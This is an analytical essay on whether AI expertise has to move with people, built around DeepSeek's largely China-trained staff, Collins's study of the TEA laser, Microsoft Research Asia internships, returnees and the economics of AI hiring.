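# DeepSeek's home-trained team as a test of whether AI know-how must travel with people

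## DeepSeek, its staff and the idea of tacit knowledge

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It releases its main models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Liang Wenfeng, who studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University, founded the company in July 2023. Its money and computers came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that Liang had co-founded and that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer had been buying Nvidia chips in bulk since 2021, and only the largest Chinese technology firms could match its stock of about 10,000 A100 processors.

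| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | DeepSeek-Coder, DeepSeek-LLM | First models; the general one reused the architecture of Meta's Llama |
| May 2024 | V2 | An attention design that needs far less memory |
| December 2024 | V3 | 671 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | R1 | A reasoning model built on V3 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | Reasoning combined with the use of tools |
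| April 2026 | V4 (preview) | Up to 1.6 trillion parameters; reads a million tokens at once |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | A different architecture; built for images as well as text |

By DeepSeek's own account, these models came close to matching the most capable models of the day. DeepSeek (2025) rated V3.2 on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts V4's reasoning about three to six months behind the best closed models.

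R1 made DeepSeek famous. A week after the model's release, Nvidia's shares fell 18 per cent in a day, a loss of $589 billion in market value, and commentators looked for an explanation. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* described a flat organisation of recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. That description came from Liang's July 2024 interview, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Liang said in the interview that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas and that they were "all local".

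That runs against a common assumption about how expertise in AI spreads. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, state the assumption that workers carry AI capabilities, along with unwritten know-how, from firm to firm. They reconstructed networks of job moves from a database of about 535 million employment records, and found that a firm one standard deviation more central in the network had an enterprise value about 2.3 per cent higher the following year. Their data cover the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia but not China, and record job moves and company values but do not directly measure know-how. Their interpretation that know-how moved with the people comes from earlier research on labour mobility.

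DeepSeek looks like a counterexample to the idea that AI know-how must travel with people, and it soon entered the American policy debate as one. In a Hoover Institution analysis, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart (2026) reported that more than half of the company's researchers with known affiliations had only ever worked at Chinese institutions. They concluded that the United States faces a problem of "independence" as well as one of retention, since China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through American universities or firms. Visas and hiring strongly influence who can build the best models if know-how has to travel with people, but have little influence if papers and open weights are enough.

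### Tacit and codified knowledge

The idea that scientists depend on knowledge they cannot fully state goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He argued that people know more than they can tell. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most adults can do it, but hardly any can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride by handing over instructions.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes two Edinburgh researchers, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Its opposite, codified knowledge, is set down in words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and send it to others without anyone having to travel with it. The codified part is unusually large in AI. It includes program code and model weights, which a stranger can copy exactly, as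 well as papers and manuals.

The parenthesis in the definition covers two different kinds of knowledge. A laboratory may leave a useful number out of its papers, so that only its staff know it for a time, but a leaked email or a lucky guess is enough to spread it. An engineer may also have a feel for when a training run is going wrong, which has to stay with people because no email could convey it.

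### Copying a laser

The classic study of how such knowledge moves is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Earlier designs had worked at half an atmosphere at most. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. His study draws on interviews at all seven and on later visits to the North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

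The device suited the purpose well. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was also unmistakable, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried, using unpublished preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a change of staff. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved a person moving long term. Another British group, outside the sample, built what its members thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not make it work and gave up.

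Part of the explanation is that scientists deliberately held information back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough to let others do it. Another scientist claimed to have told nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth".

The more interesting failures happened even though nobody was hiding anything. A circuit diagram shows that a lead connects the capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the lead should be. Builders who had only the diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long and its inductance too high, so the laser would not fire. Builders who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and they copied it without needing to understand why it was there.

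The source laboratories did not always understand either, so contact with them can evidently pass on mistaken beliefs as well as skill. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying. But another had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

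Collins studied only seven laboratories, which he found by asking each one for the names of others. This method was likely to miss a group working alone from the journals, and such a group would have refuted him. He therefore looked for such groups by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checking research grant applications and searching citations, but he found none. Even so, he declined to say that nobody could ever build the laser from written sources alone, because a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. One British government laboratory and one French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. The literature was also improving. By 1974 one article offered scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to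 check the tolerances.

### Skills that die and skills that people rebuild

Nuclear weapons are a case with far higher stakes and far more determined copyists. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that much of the necessary skill resides in people. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, they argued, the skill would die with its holders, and recovering it would be closer to reinventing it than to looking it up. They estimated that the United States had a few dozen fully experienced designers and that the number was falling.

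The evidence on copying is the part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's work that matters for DeepSeek. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American design in 1945 and simply set out to reproduce it. This took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain tried to copy the same design and also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project. The British result was significantly different from the American design.

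Neither delay is a clean measure of missing know-how. As Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war and had to create an entire industry to produce the materials. Still, the two cases are hard to reconcile with the view that people from the source are decisive. Britain was slow even though it had such people, while the Soviet team succeeded by working from a description. Its physicists, who were among the best in Europe and had first call on the state's resources, developed the missing skills themselves.

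### Absorptive capacity

The Soviet physicists had what economists and management scholars call absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to judge and use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about related things. This prior knowledge ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field. Collins had likewise noticed that the number of visits a laser laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it started with.

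DeepSeek started with experience in large-scale computing. High-Flyer built its first large computing cluster in 2019, and by 2022 its second cluster held 5,000 A100 processors, with file-storage and communication software that its own engineers had written. A team with that background can learn more from a published paper than a team without it. So if DeepSeek did learn mainly by reading, that would show only that papers are enough for a group already skilled in large-scale computing.

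### What could be tacit in training a large model

Training a language model is in one way the opposite of building a laser, because every step runs as code, and code is codified knowledge by definition. Researchers use their judgement to decide what to run. DeepSeek's V4 report is a good example because it is so detailed about most things other than these decisions.

The report gives the learning rates and the maximum batch size (94.4 million tokens for the larger model), but not the proportions of the training data. It lists only the ingredients of the mixture of more than 32 trillion tokens, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. The proportions would fit in a small table, so they are a secret rather than a skill. Knowing how to choose them for the next model, without being able to test every mixture at full scale, is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

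DeepSeek's engineers also had to rescue V4's training when it went wrong. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small subnetworks. During training the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, kept jumping upwards, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse, and found two remedies. One computes the router's choices from a slightly older copy of the parameters. It adds about 20 per cent to the running time while it is on, so the system switches it on only after a jump. The other caps certain values at 10. The team writes that why these remedies work "remains an open question". One of Collins's laser builders similarly had four theories of how the device worked that contradicted each other.

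A third example is knowing which published ideas break at scale. In an ordinary network each layer adds its output to a running signal. Hyper-Connections, a technique that another group had published, widens this signal into several parallel streams and lets the network learn how to mix them:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here $X_l$ holds the streams before layer $l$, $F_l$ is the layer, $A_l$ and $C_l$ carry the signal into and out of it, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became numerically unstable when they stacked many such layers. They fixed this by requiring every $B_l$ to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one. Such a matrix cannot enlarge the signal, and neither can a product of many of them, so the mixing stays stable at any depth.

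The last two examples are no longer tacit, because DeepSeek published them. Knowledge that only a few engineers have one year may be published the next, and latecomers can then learn it by reading. A team can still discover what remains unwritten by experimenting, but the experiments are expensive. Mok points out that the well-known figure of $5.576 million for V3 covers the final training run but not the earlier research and trials. A team without experienced advisers would have to pay for such trials to gain the experience it lacks.

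### The strong claim and the weak claim

The claim that AI know-how travels with people can be strong or weak. The strong version is that a team cannot get near the frontier without members who learned their craft at the leading laboratories. The weak version is that such members make getting there faster or cheaper.

One clear counterexample would disprove the strong claim, which is why Liang's remark attracted so much interest. Defenders of the claim can dispute whether three to six months behind counts as near. They can also question what counts as having learned at a leading laboratory. Collins found that eight of the twelve links between laser laboratories involved no long-term move by anyone, so a team with no returnees has not necessarily worked without contact. The claim could also be true in one year and false a few years later, as more of the know-how is published.

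The weak claim is much harder to refute, and DeepSeek's success is not evidence against it. Liang seems to accept something like it, telling the interviewer that there are "no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost". A home-trained team may reach the frontier and still have spent months or millions of dollars that one experienced colleague would have saved. Testing this would require comparing laboratories that have different staff but are otherwise similar, especially in computing power.

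## The view that home training and published research are enough

Liang Wenfeng made the best-known statement of this view in a July 2024 interview, two months after DeepSeek released V2. The interviewer raised the common belief that the 50 best people in the field might not work for Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang grants that they may not be in China but adds that "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". He also said that closed methods give only a temporary lead, and that even OpenAI's had not stopped others from catching up.

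In May 2023 Liang had already told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that large language models were all built on published papers and code, and that both big companies and start-ups would have their own by the following year. The forecast was about right, since by mid-2024 China had seven large-model start-ups, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had their own models. Liang also said that a team content to copy could work from public papers and open code and succeed in a few training runs, but that research cost more because it took many comparative experiments and more capable people.

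Liang's best example of home-grown research is V2's attention design, called multi-head latent attention. A language model stores a set of numbers for every token it processes so that it can use them later, and on long texts these take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's design compresses them to between 5 and 13 per cent of the memory the usual design needs. He says a young researcher summarised the main ways attention mechanisms had evolved and then thought of an alternative, which a team spent months getting to work. Nobody abroad had this know-how to bring to Hangzhou. The example is weaker evidence about the rest of DeepSeek's work, where the leading laboratories had experience that it lacked.

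### Hiring for ability over experience

Liang told Yu that High-Flyer recruited for ability rather than experience and filled its core technical posts mainly with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. He argued that an experienced person will say at once how something should be done, while an inexperienced one has to work it out and may find an answer that better suits the present case. The V2 team also consisted of recent graduates and doctoral students.

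Liang had seen a local team succeed once before, at High-Flyer. Yu points out that the founders of nearly all of China's leading quantitative funds had worked at American or European hedge funds, and that High-Flyer was the exception. It started with a local team and was managing 100 billion yuan within six years. Even so, Liang conceded that a company with short-term goals is right to hire experienced people, which comes close to the weak claim that such people save time.

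Calling DeepSeek's core team "inexperienced" can also mislead, because many of its members were new to industry but had research experience. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that the team's median member had more citations than the median author credited on OpenAI's o1 model.

DeepSeek's hiring in 2026 kept to the rule at first. In June the company set out to at least double every department and advertised 33 kinds of post (Xu, 2026, *DeepSeek on hiring spree*). In its announcement, it promised newcomers the most important tasks straight away and said it had "never sought geniuses". The September drive, by contrast, had about 150 openings for senior engineers with two to ten years' experience and none for researchers (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*).

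So DeepSeek now hires experienced people, at least in engineering. The company, which had more than 300 staff by the release of V4, wants the new staff to build the servers and computing platforms behind its online services and AI agents. Liang had always thought experience useful for urgent, well-understood work like this. Hiring for it does not count against home training, since engineers can learn to run large online services at Chinese internet companies.

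### The leaked minutes of May 2026

Liang spoke about talent again at a meeting with investors in May 2026, if a leaked transcript is genuine. The 42-page document spread online in July, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. According to the document's explanatory note, quoted in *This 42-Page PDF Really Is Very "Liang Wenfeng"* (Yao, 2026), speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it, without marking who was speaking, and some names and figures may be wrong. Yao searched for the recording and found no public copy.

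Some evidence still supports the transcript's authenticity. *What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss in the 3-Hour-44-Minute Closed-Door Meeting?* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek said the meeting had taken place and the content was authentic. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended its next funding round within days of the remarks going viral. The pause proves little, because a forgery could have caused the same embarrassment. The transcript is probably a fair guide to what Liang argued, but not to his exact words.

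Liang attributed the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Computing power may affect talent because researchers learn by running experiments, so those with more chips gain more experience. Liang was speaking to people whose money could buy chips, which gave him a motive to stress that shortage over others. In 2024 he had blamed part of the gap on less efficient training methods.

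An investor also asked where the industry most needed skilled people. In the translation by Momentum Works (2026), a consultancy that follows Asian technology companies, Liang answered that every young industry is short of talent, but that the shortage passes within two or three years because people can be trained quickly. His examples were the first website builders, the engineers who ran internet servers, and airline pilots. He thought the shortage in AI had already eased a great deal.

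These comparisons are loose. Thousands of people could already build websites or fly aircraft and were free to teach others, whereas only a few companies have trained a frontier model, and they keep much of what they know secret. DeepSeek's history is better evidence. It began hiring at the end of 2022 and released R1 a little over two years later, in January 2025, although some of its early staff came from High-Flyer and already knew large-scale computing.

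ChinaTalk's notes on the 2024 interview cite Sholto Douglas as an American parallel. After he had spent only a year and a half in the field, a fellow researcher called him one of the most important people behind Google's Gemini models. But Douglas learned inside Google, among colleagues who had done such work before. His case shows that a gifted newcomer can learn quickly, but not whether one can do so without experienced colleagues.

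### Know-how that stays with the team

Liang believes that some important knowledge is not in the papers. When an interviewer asked him in 2024 what would protect a company that gives its inventions away, he said that its colleagues accumulate know-how as they work, and he called this team DeepSeek's "moat". In the 2026 transcript, the team's stability is the one thing he cannot compromise on, according to Phoenix's *Contents of Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Investor Meeting Revealed* (2026). Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, called a ban on poaching staff the hardest red line of the funding round.

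This seems to conflict with the claim that talent is plentiful and quick to train, because a company that could easily replace its researchers would have less reason to guard them. Both can be true if the value lies in a group that has learned to work together rather than in any single member. Liang seems to mean this. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that he repeatedly told the investors that DeepSeek consists of "regular people" who succeed through teamwork. On this reading, he accepts that know-how resides in people and denies only that they must bring it from abroad.

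He does not extend the argument to every technology. He said in 2024 that many Chinese chip projects struggle because they have no technical community around them and only "second-hand information". ChinaTalk's notes similarly suggest that chip manufacturing takes years of industrial experience, while a sharp person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms. The view therefore depends on how much AI knowledge is written down.

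### The American version of the argument

Zegart and Johnston had already made a similar argument in 2025, when they warned about China's independence. They inferred from staff records that the country can develop world-class AI talent "without relying on Western expertise".

*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) argues that export controls and spending on computing cannot fully meet the challenge. It recommends that the United States, which depends heavily on foreign researchers, compete much harder for them and improve science and mathematics teaching in its own schools. Liang's account instead supports chip controls, which would be the most effective tool the United States has if computing power explains the whole gap. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans, not money.

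The same two authors also provide evidence for the opposite view. Their first paper describes a "one-way knowledge transfer" by researchers who spent time at American institutions and then returned to China, and their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution says these researchers took with them methods built in the American research system. Both can be true of one company, since some staff may have learned at home and others abroad. But a mixed team's results cannot show what its home-trained members would have achieved alone.

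Zegart and Johnston's records suggest that half of the core team members with known affiliations, all of whom co-wrote the V2 paper, had spent part of their careers at institutions abroad. That casts doubt on Liang's claim that nobody on the team had come back from overseas, which would make V2 a clearer test if it were true.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs as follows:

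1. Papers, code and open weights contain most of what a team needs to build a model near the frontier, and a capable team can discover the rest by experiment.
2. Chinese universities and companies can train people to do this.
3. DeepSeek built models near the frontier with people who had trained in China.
4. Those people did not depend on know-how from anyone who had trained abroad.
5. Therefore AI know-how does not have to arrive with people from the leading laboratories.

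Evidence for the fourth step is the hardest to find, and people often skip the step by assuming that anyone educated in China learned nothing from people trained abroad. In *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (Times Higher Education, 2025), Marina Zhang, an associate professor at the University of Technology Sydney, said that DeepSeek's founders and core technical staff were almost all educated at Chinese universities. She credited their earlier work at places such as Tsinghua University's AIR laboratory and Peking University's Wang Xuan Institute. Students in such laboratories learn by working beside a supervisor, and a Chinese degree does not show where that supervisor trained.

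Know-how may also pass between colleagues. A graduate who has never left China may share an office with someone who spent years at an American university, and may learn in a month what took that person years. Employment histories would not show this contact, just as they would not show the visits and telephone calls between Collins's laser builders.

How much this damages the argument depends on what the teachers and colleagues passed on. A professor with an American doctorate can show students how to choose a problem, design an experiment and judge the result. Such teaching does not contradict Liang, who does not claim that Chinese AI developed in isolation. He says Chinese companies relied for decades on the work of a Western technical community, and he wants them to start contributing. But the same professor probably could not teach anyone to keep a very large training run stable without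 having worked at one of the few companies that do it. If DeepSeek's staff learned that skill from a veteran of such a company, the argument's fourth step fails.

The conclusion about national independence is easier to defend because it concerns the present, not the past. Professors who trained in America can teach students who never need to go there. In that case, foreign training was necessary only for the professors' generation, and Zegart and Johnston's warning stands. But some of DeepSeek's know-how would still have travelled with people, through those professors.

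### What the view predicts

If home training and published research are enough, laboratories with hardly any returnees should do about as well as those that recruit heavily from abroad, given the same computing power. Outsiders should also be able to rebuild a leading company's secret method without hiring anyone who worked on it. And if Liang is right about computing power, Chinese companies should narrow the gap with the leaders as they obtain more chips, whoever they employ.

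If a laboratory stalled for years and then advanced quickly after hiring a veteran of OpenAI or Google, that would be strong evidence against the view, particularly if the same thing happened at several others. The view would also be weaker if returnees turned out to have done the decisive work on DeepSeek's main papers, even as a minority of the authors. Finishing later than the leaders would not refute it, but Liang would find it much harder to explain a lag that lasted for years between laboratories with equal computing power and equally good data.

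## The view that know-how still arrived with people

A researcher can learn from the leading laboratories without leaving China. Microsoft runs a laboratory in Beijing, and some of the professors and managers who train young Chinese researchers once worked abroad. So DeepSeek's staff could be mostly home-trained and still have relied on mobility-driven diffusion, the spread of know-how through people who move between institutions or countries.

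Contacts of this kind are easy to find. It is harder to show that DeepSeek learned anything useful through them, and harder still to show that it could not have learned the same thing from reading or experiment.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory, part of Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), in 1998. Chinese doctoral students intern there, and some take joint doctorates with the lab. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank critical of Microsoft's work in China, argues that the company "trained a generation of Chinese AI experts".

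That description fits several of DeepSeek's leading researchers. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University* lists 18 core contributors to R1, and at least four of them had been interns or staff at Microsoft. Zhenda Xie, who works on training DeepSeek's base models, had also been at Microsoft.

| Researcher | At Microsoft | Degree | At DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daya Guo | Intern, 2017–2023 | Joint doctorate, Sun Yat-sen University and MSRA | Core contributor to DeepSeek-Coder, V2, V3 and R1 |
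| Yu Wu | Researcher, 2019–2023 | Doctorate, Beihang University | Head of the alignment team |
| Zhihong Shao | Intern when he co-wrote a 2023 paper | Doctoral study, Tsinghua University | First author of DeepSeekMath |
| Zhibin Gou | Intern when he co-wrote the same paper | Master's, Tsinghua University | Mathematical reasoning in R1 |
| Zhenda Xie | Intern, 2018–2023 | Doctorate, Tsinghua University | Pre-training and scaling |

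Xie lists his internship dates on his website. Wu's connection was the longest. According to Asia Times, he was an MSRA intern from 2013 until he joined the staff in 2019. The evidence for the other two interns is a footnote in their joint paper, *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which describes the work as done during an internship at Microsoft.

The paper also gives an idea of what an intern could learn there. The researchers wanted open models to solve mathematics problems by alternating between reasoning in words and running short programs. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write solutions in this style, kept about 16,000 that reached the right answer, and trained Meta's open models on them. They then sampled 64 solutions per question from the trained models, kept the correct ones, had a larger model repair some of the wrong ones, and trained again. Their 34-billion-parameter model solved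 50.8 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and was the first open model to solve more than half.

Sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones resembles the way DeepSeek later trained R1, by rewarding answers that a program verified as correct. Some of the same people worked on both methods. Shao's CV lists *ToRA* next to *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind R1. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others. *DeepSeekMath* has 11 authors, three of whom had been at Microsoft.

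But the internship had little to do with training a frontier model. Gou and Shao adjusted models that Meta had already trained, using 69,000 examples, which did not prepare them to keep a training run stable over trillions of tokens. The team also released its code and models, so outsiders could learn much of the method by reading. Nobody at Microsoft could have taught them GRPO, because DeepSeek's own team invented it. MSRA most plausibly gave them practice in choosing problems and running experiments beside experts, which a good Chinese university laboratory might also have given them.

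GRPO also has a link to Hong Kong. According to *Junxiao Song*, a profile on the website of Song's doctoral supervisor, Daniel Palomar, Song proposed the method. He earned his doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he worked on optimisation methods for signal processing. Whether he counts as home-trained depends on how one classifies Hong Kong's universities, which teach in English and recruit staff from around the world.

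The Beijing route has since narrowed. According to Asia Times, MSRA reportedly stopped taking interns from eight Chinese universities in early 2023 because of concerns about military links. One of them was the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, where Gou earned his first degree.

### Professors who came back

The best-known returnee among China's computer science teachers is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004. A year later he founded a selective undergraduate programme there, usually called the Yao Class, and taught what he had learned abroad to students who had never left China.

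The Yao Class does not explain R1, however. College Towns identified where nine of the core contributors earned their first degrees, and none earned theirs at Tsinghua. Gou and Shao went there only as postgraduates.

The writer at College Towns found that they had been mostly wrong to expect DeepSeek's staff to have learned from professors with Western training. Only one of six supervisors at Peking and Tsinghua universities, Yingfei Xiong, had a foreign degree. He earned his doctorate in Tokyo and then worked at Waterloo in Canada. Gou's and Shao's supervisors both trained in China. The main exception outside this group is Baining Guo, a Microsoft scientist with a doctorate from Cornell, who supervised Xie as an adjunct professor at Tsinghua.

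Even at MSRA, an American company's laboratory, most of Xie's day-to-day mentors had also studied in China. These mentors may have passed on the company's ways of working, but they had not learned them at an American university.

The sample is small because only a few of DeepSeek's staff name their supervisors. Degree records also omit shorter stays abroad. Han Hu, one of Xie's mentors, took both his degrees at Tsinghua but had been a visiting student at the University of Pennsylvania. Still, the evidence weakens the argument that DeepSeek's researchers learned American methods second-hand from their professors. For R1's authors, the link through Microsoft is much better documented.

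### Moves between Chinese companies

Know-how can also reach a company through recruits from its domestic rivals, some of them led by returnees. DeepSeek made little use of this route in its early years, when it hired mostly new graduates. Of 172 researchers who had contributed to three generations of its models, more than 70 per cent were under 30, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese report.

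There were a few exceptions. LabIndex lists Deli Chen, a core researcher on R1's reasoning, as having worked on AI for Tencent's WeChat from 2021 to 2023, and Wu came from Microsoft. A few experienced people can influence a much larger group, particularly when one of them runs a team, as Wu does. The average age of the staff therefore does not show how much they learned from veterans.

Other Chinese laboratories sought out veterans. KrASIA reported that Jiang Daxin staffed his company, StepFun, with former colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA). The Washington Times (2025) covered a survey of Chinese AI leaders who had American training or had worked for American employers. They included Wang Zhongyuan, a former researcher at MSRA and Facebook who heads the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

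Asia Times traces careers at Alibaba that illustrate how know-how might pass from a returnee to home-trained staff and then to another company. Jingren Zhou, who had a doctorate from Columbia University and had worked for Microsoft, joined Alibaba in 2016 and later ran its research academy. Chang Zhou, a graduate of Fudan and Peking universities, joined the academy in 2017 and worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. In July 2024 he left for ByteDance with about ten engineers, and Alibaba reportedly sued him.

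The lawsuit suggests Alibaba thought it had lost something valuable. But Chang Zhou had spent seven years there and must have learned a great deal from his own work. Outsiders cannot tell, and he might not know himself, how much of the know-how he took to ByteDance had first come from America.

### Returns from abroad in 2025 and 2026

Some of DeepSeek's researchers did come back from abroad. College Towns found two among VL2's authors, though neither was a core contributor to R1. VL2 is a model that handles images and text. Zizheng Pan had a doctorate from Monash University in Australia and had apparently interned at Nvidia, and Xingchao Liu had studied at the University of Texas at Austin.

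Yao Shunyu, the most prominent recent returnee, went to Tencent and was its principal AI researcher by January 2026. He had graduated from the Yao Class, taken a doctorate at Princeton and worked at OpenAI. If know-how has to arrive with people, a Chinese laboratory needs people like him.

Yao's opinion gives that idea little support. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of talks at a Beijing conference, he says the initial training of large models is very hard. But he adds that once someone has proved something can be done, Chinese teams are confident they can "basically figure it out" within months. He thinks China has very many strong researchers but may have too few who will risk their time on unproven ideas. He had reason to flatter his new colleagues, but he had also seen OpenAI from the inside.

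Liu Sha (2026), in *The returnees*, reported that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China. The available figures measure something slightly different. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the results of a study by the think tank Carnegie China:

| Share of top AI researchers working in | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |

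These shares count people by where they work, so they combine returnees with researchers who never left. The Information attributes the change to more Chinese researchers choosing to stay and work in China. If that is right, much of the increase comes from people with less foreign experience than their predecessors, which weakens the view that such experience is necessary. Peking and Tsinghua universities lead the study's ranking of employers, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). The ranking is therefore weak evidence about who works at the companies that build large models.

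Foreign recruits are a much smaller group. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had gone the other way. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but people who bring know-how from America are still far more likely to be Chinese returnees. None of these sources gives the number of researchers who have moved from American AI companies to Chinese ones.

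Tighter borders may reduce the flow of less prominent people. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster CNA, Li, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. This prediction assumes that these students and engineers have knowledge that is not in papers.

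### Departures from DeepSeek

Rivals have also been hiring DeepSeek's researchers. V4's technical report lists ten former employees among its nearly 300 contributors, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. Since the second half of 2025, at least five key researchers have left for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai.

LabIndex names several researchers who left DeepSeek. Yao Shunyu's team at Tencent hired Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first general language model, late in 2025. Ruan Chong, who had been with the group since its High-Flyer days, joined DeepRoute.ai in January 2026. Wei Haoran, who led work on reading text from images, left around the Chinese New Year. Guo Daya, a core author of R1, left at about the same time. Tech Buzz China (2026) reports that he joined ByteDance to lead work on AI agents.

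ByteDance, which reportedly hired Guo, is unlikely to have wanted DeepSeek's secrets about agents, because DeepSeek had done less work on them than its competitors. It may have wanted his experience with reinforcement learning, which is useful for training agents, or simply an outstanding researcher.

Wang's move put someone who had learned at DeepSeek on the same team as someone who had learned at OpenAI. If Tencent's models now improve quickly, either man's experience could be the reason, as could the money and chips Tencent has committed to the effort. To separate these causes, observers would need to know which methods changed after each man arrived.

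Few people left DeepSeek, and LabIndex found no sign of a group exodus. Core authors of the first model and of R1 had gone before V4 appeared in April 2026, yet DeepSeek still finished it, so by then the company evidently did not depend on any one of them. But they could have passed their knowledge to colleagues before leaving, which makes V4's completion weak evidence against the idea that know-how resides in people. It fits Liang's belief that the know-how belongs to a team.

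### What companies pay for

One argument for this view is that companies offer large sums to hire their rivals' employees. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites the example of Meta, which reportedly offered leading AI researchers packages of between $200 million and $500 million in 2025. According to this argument, no company would pay so much for people who had worked at a competitor if papers, which anyone can download for free, contained everything that mattered.

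The offers are large next to the cost of DeepSeek's computing but small next to the budgets of the largest American companies. The lowest would have paid for about 36 training runs like V3's final one, which cost $5.576 million. Li and colleagues note that Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. A company of that size would recover $200 million if one researcher made that spending just over 0.1 per cent more effective.

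High pay is therefore strong evidence only that experienced people save time or money. A rich company would pay to save a few weeks even if a patient team could work everything out alone. Meta's offers do not show that a team needs such people to reach the frontier.

They also don't show that Meta was buying secrets. An exceptional researcher is valuable to any employer, whether or not their last one had secrets, and a famous recruit may attract others. Li and colleagues found that the top tenth of firms received 73.0 per cent of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010. Firms that had already hired many AI workers later attracted disproportionately more. Li and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect lasting differences in firms' appeal to workers or capacity to hire.

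There is some evidence that recruits bring more than their own ability. Wang and colleagues used job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI workers between more than 16,000 American companies. They found that a company became more productive when the firms it hired from had invested heavily in AI. The gain was two to three times as large as the equivalent gain for ordinary information technology, after allowing for the number of workers. The result held when they used differences in how states enforce non-compete agreements to separate the effect of hiring from other influences.

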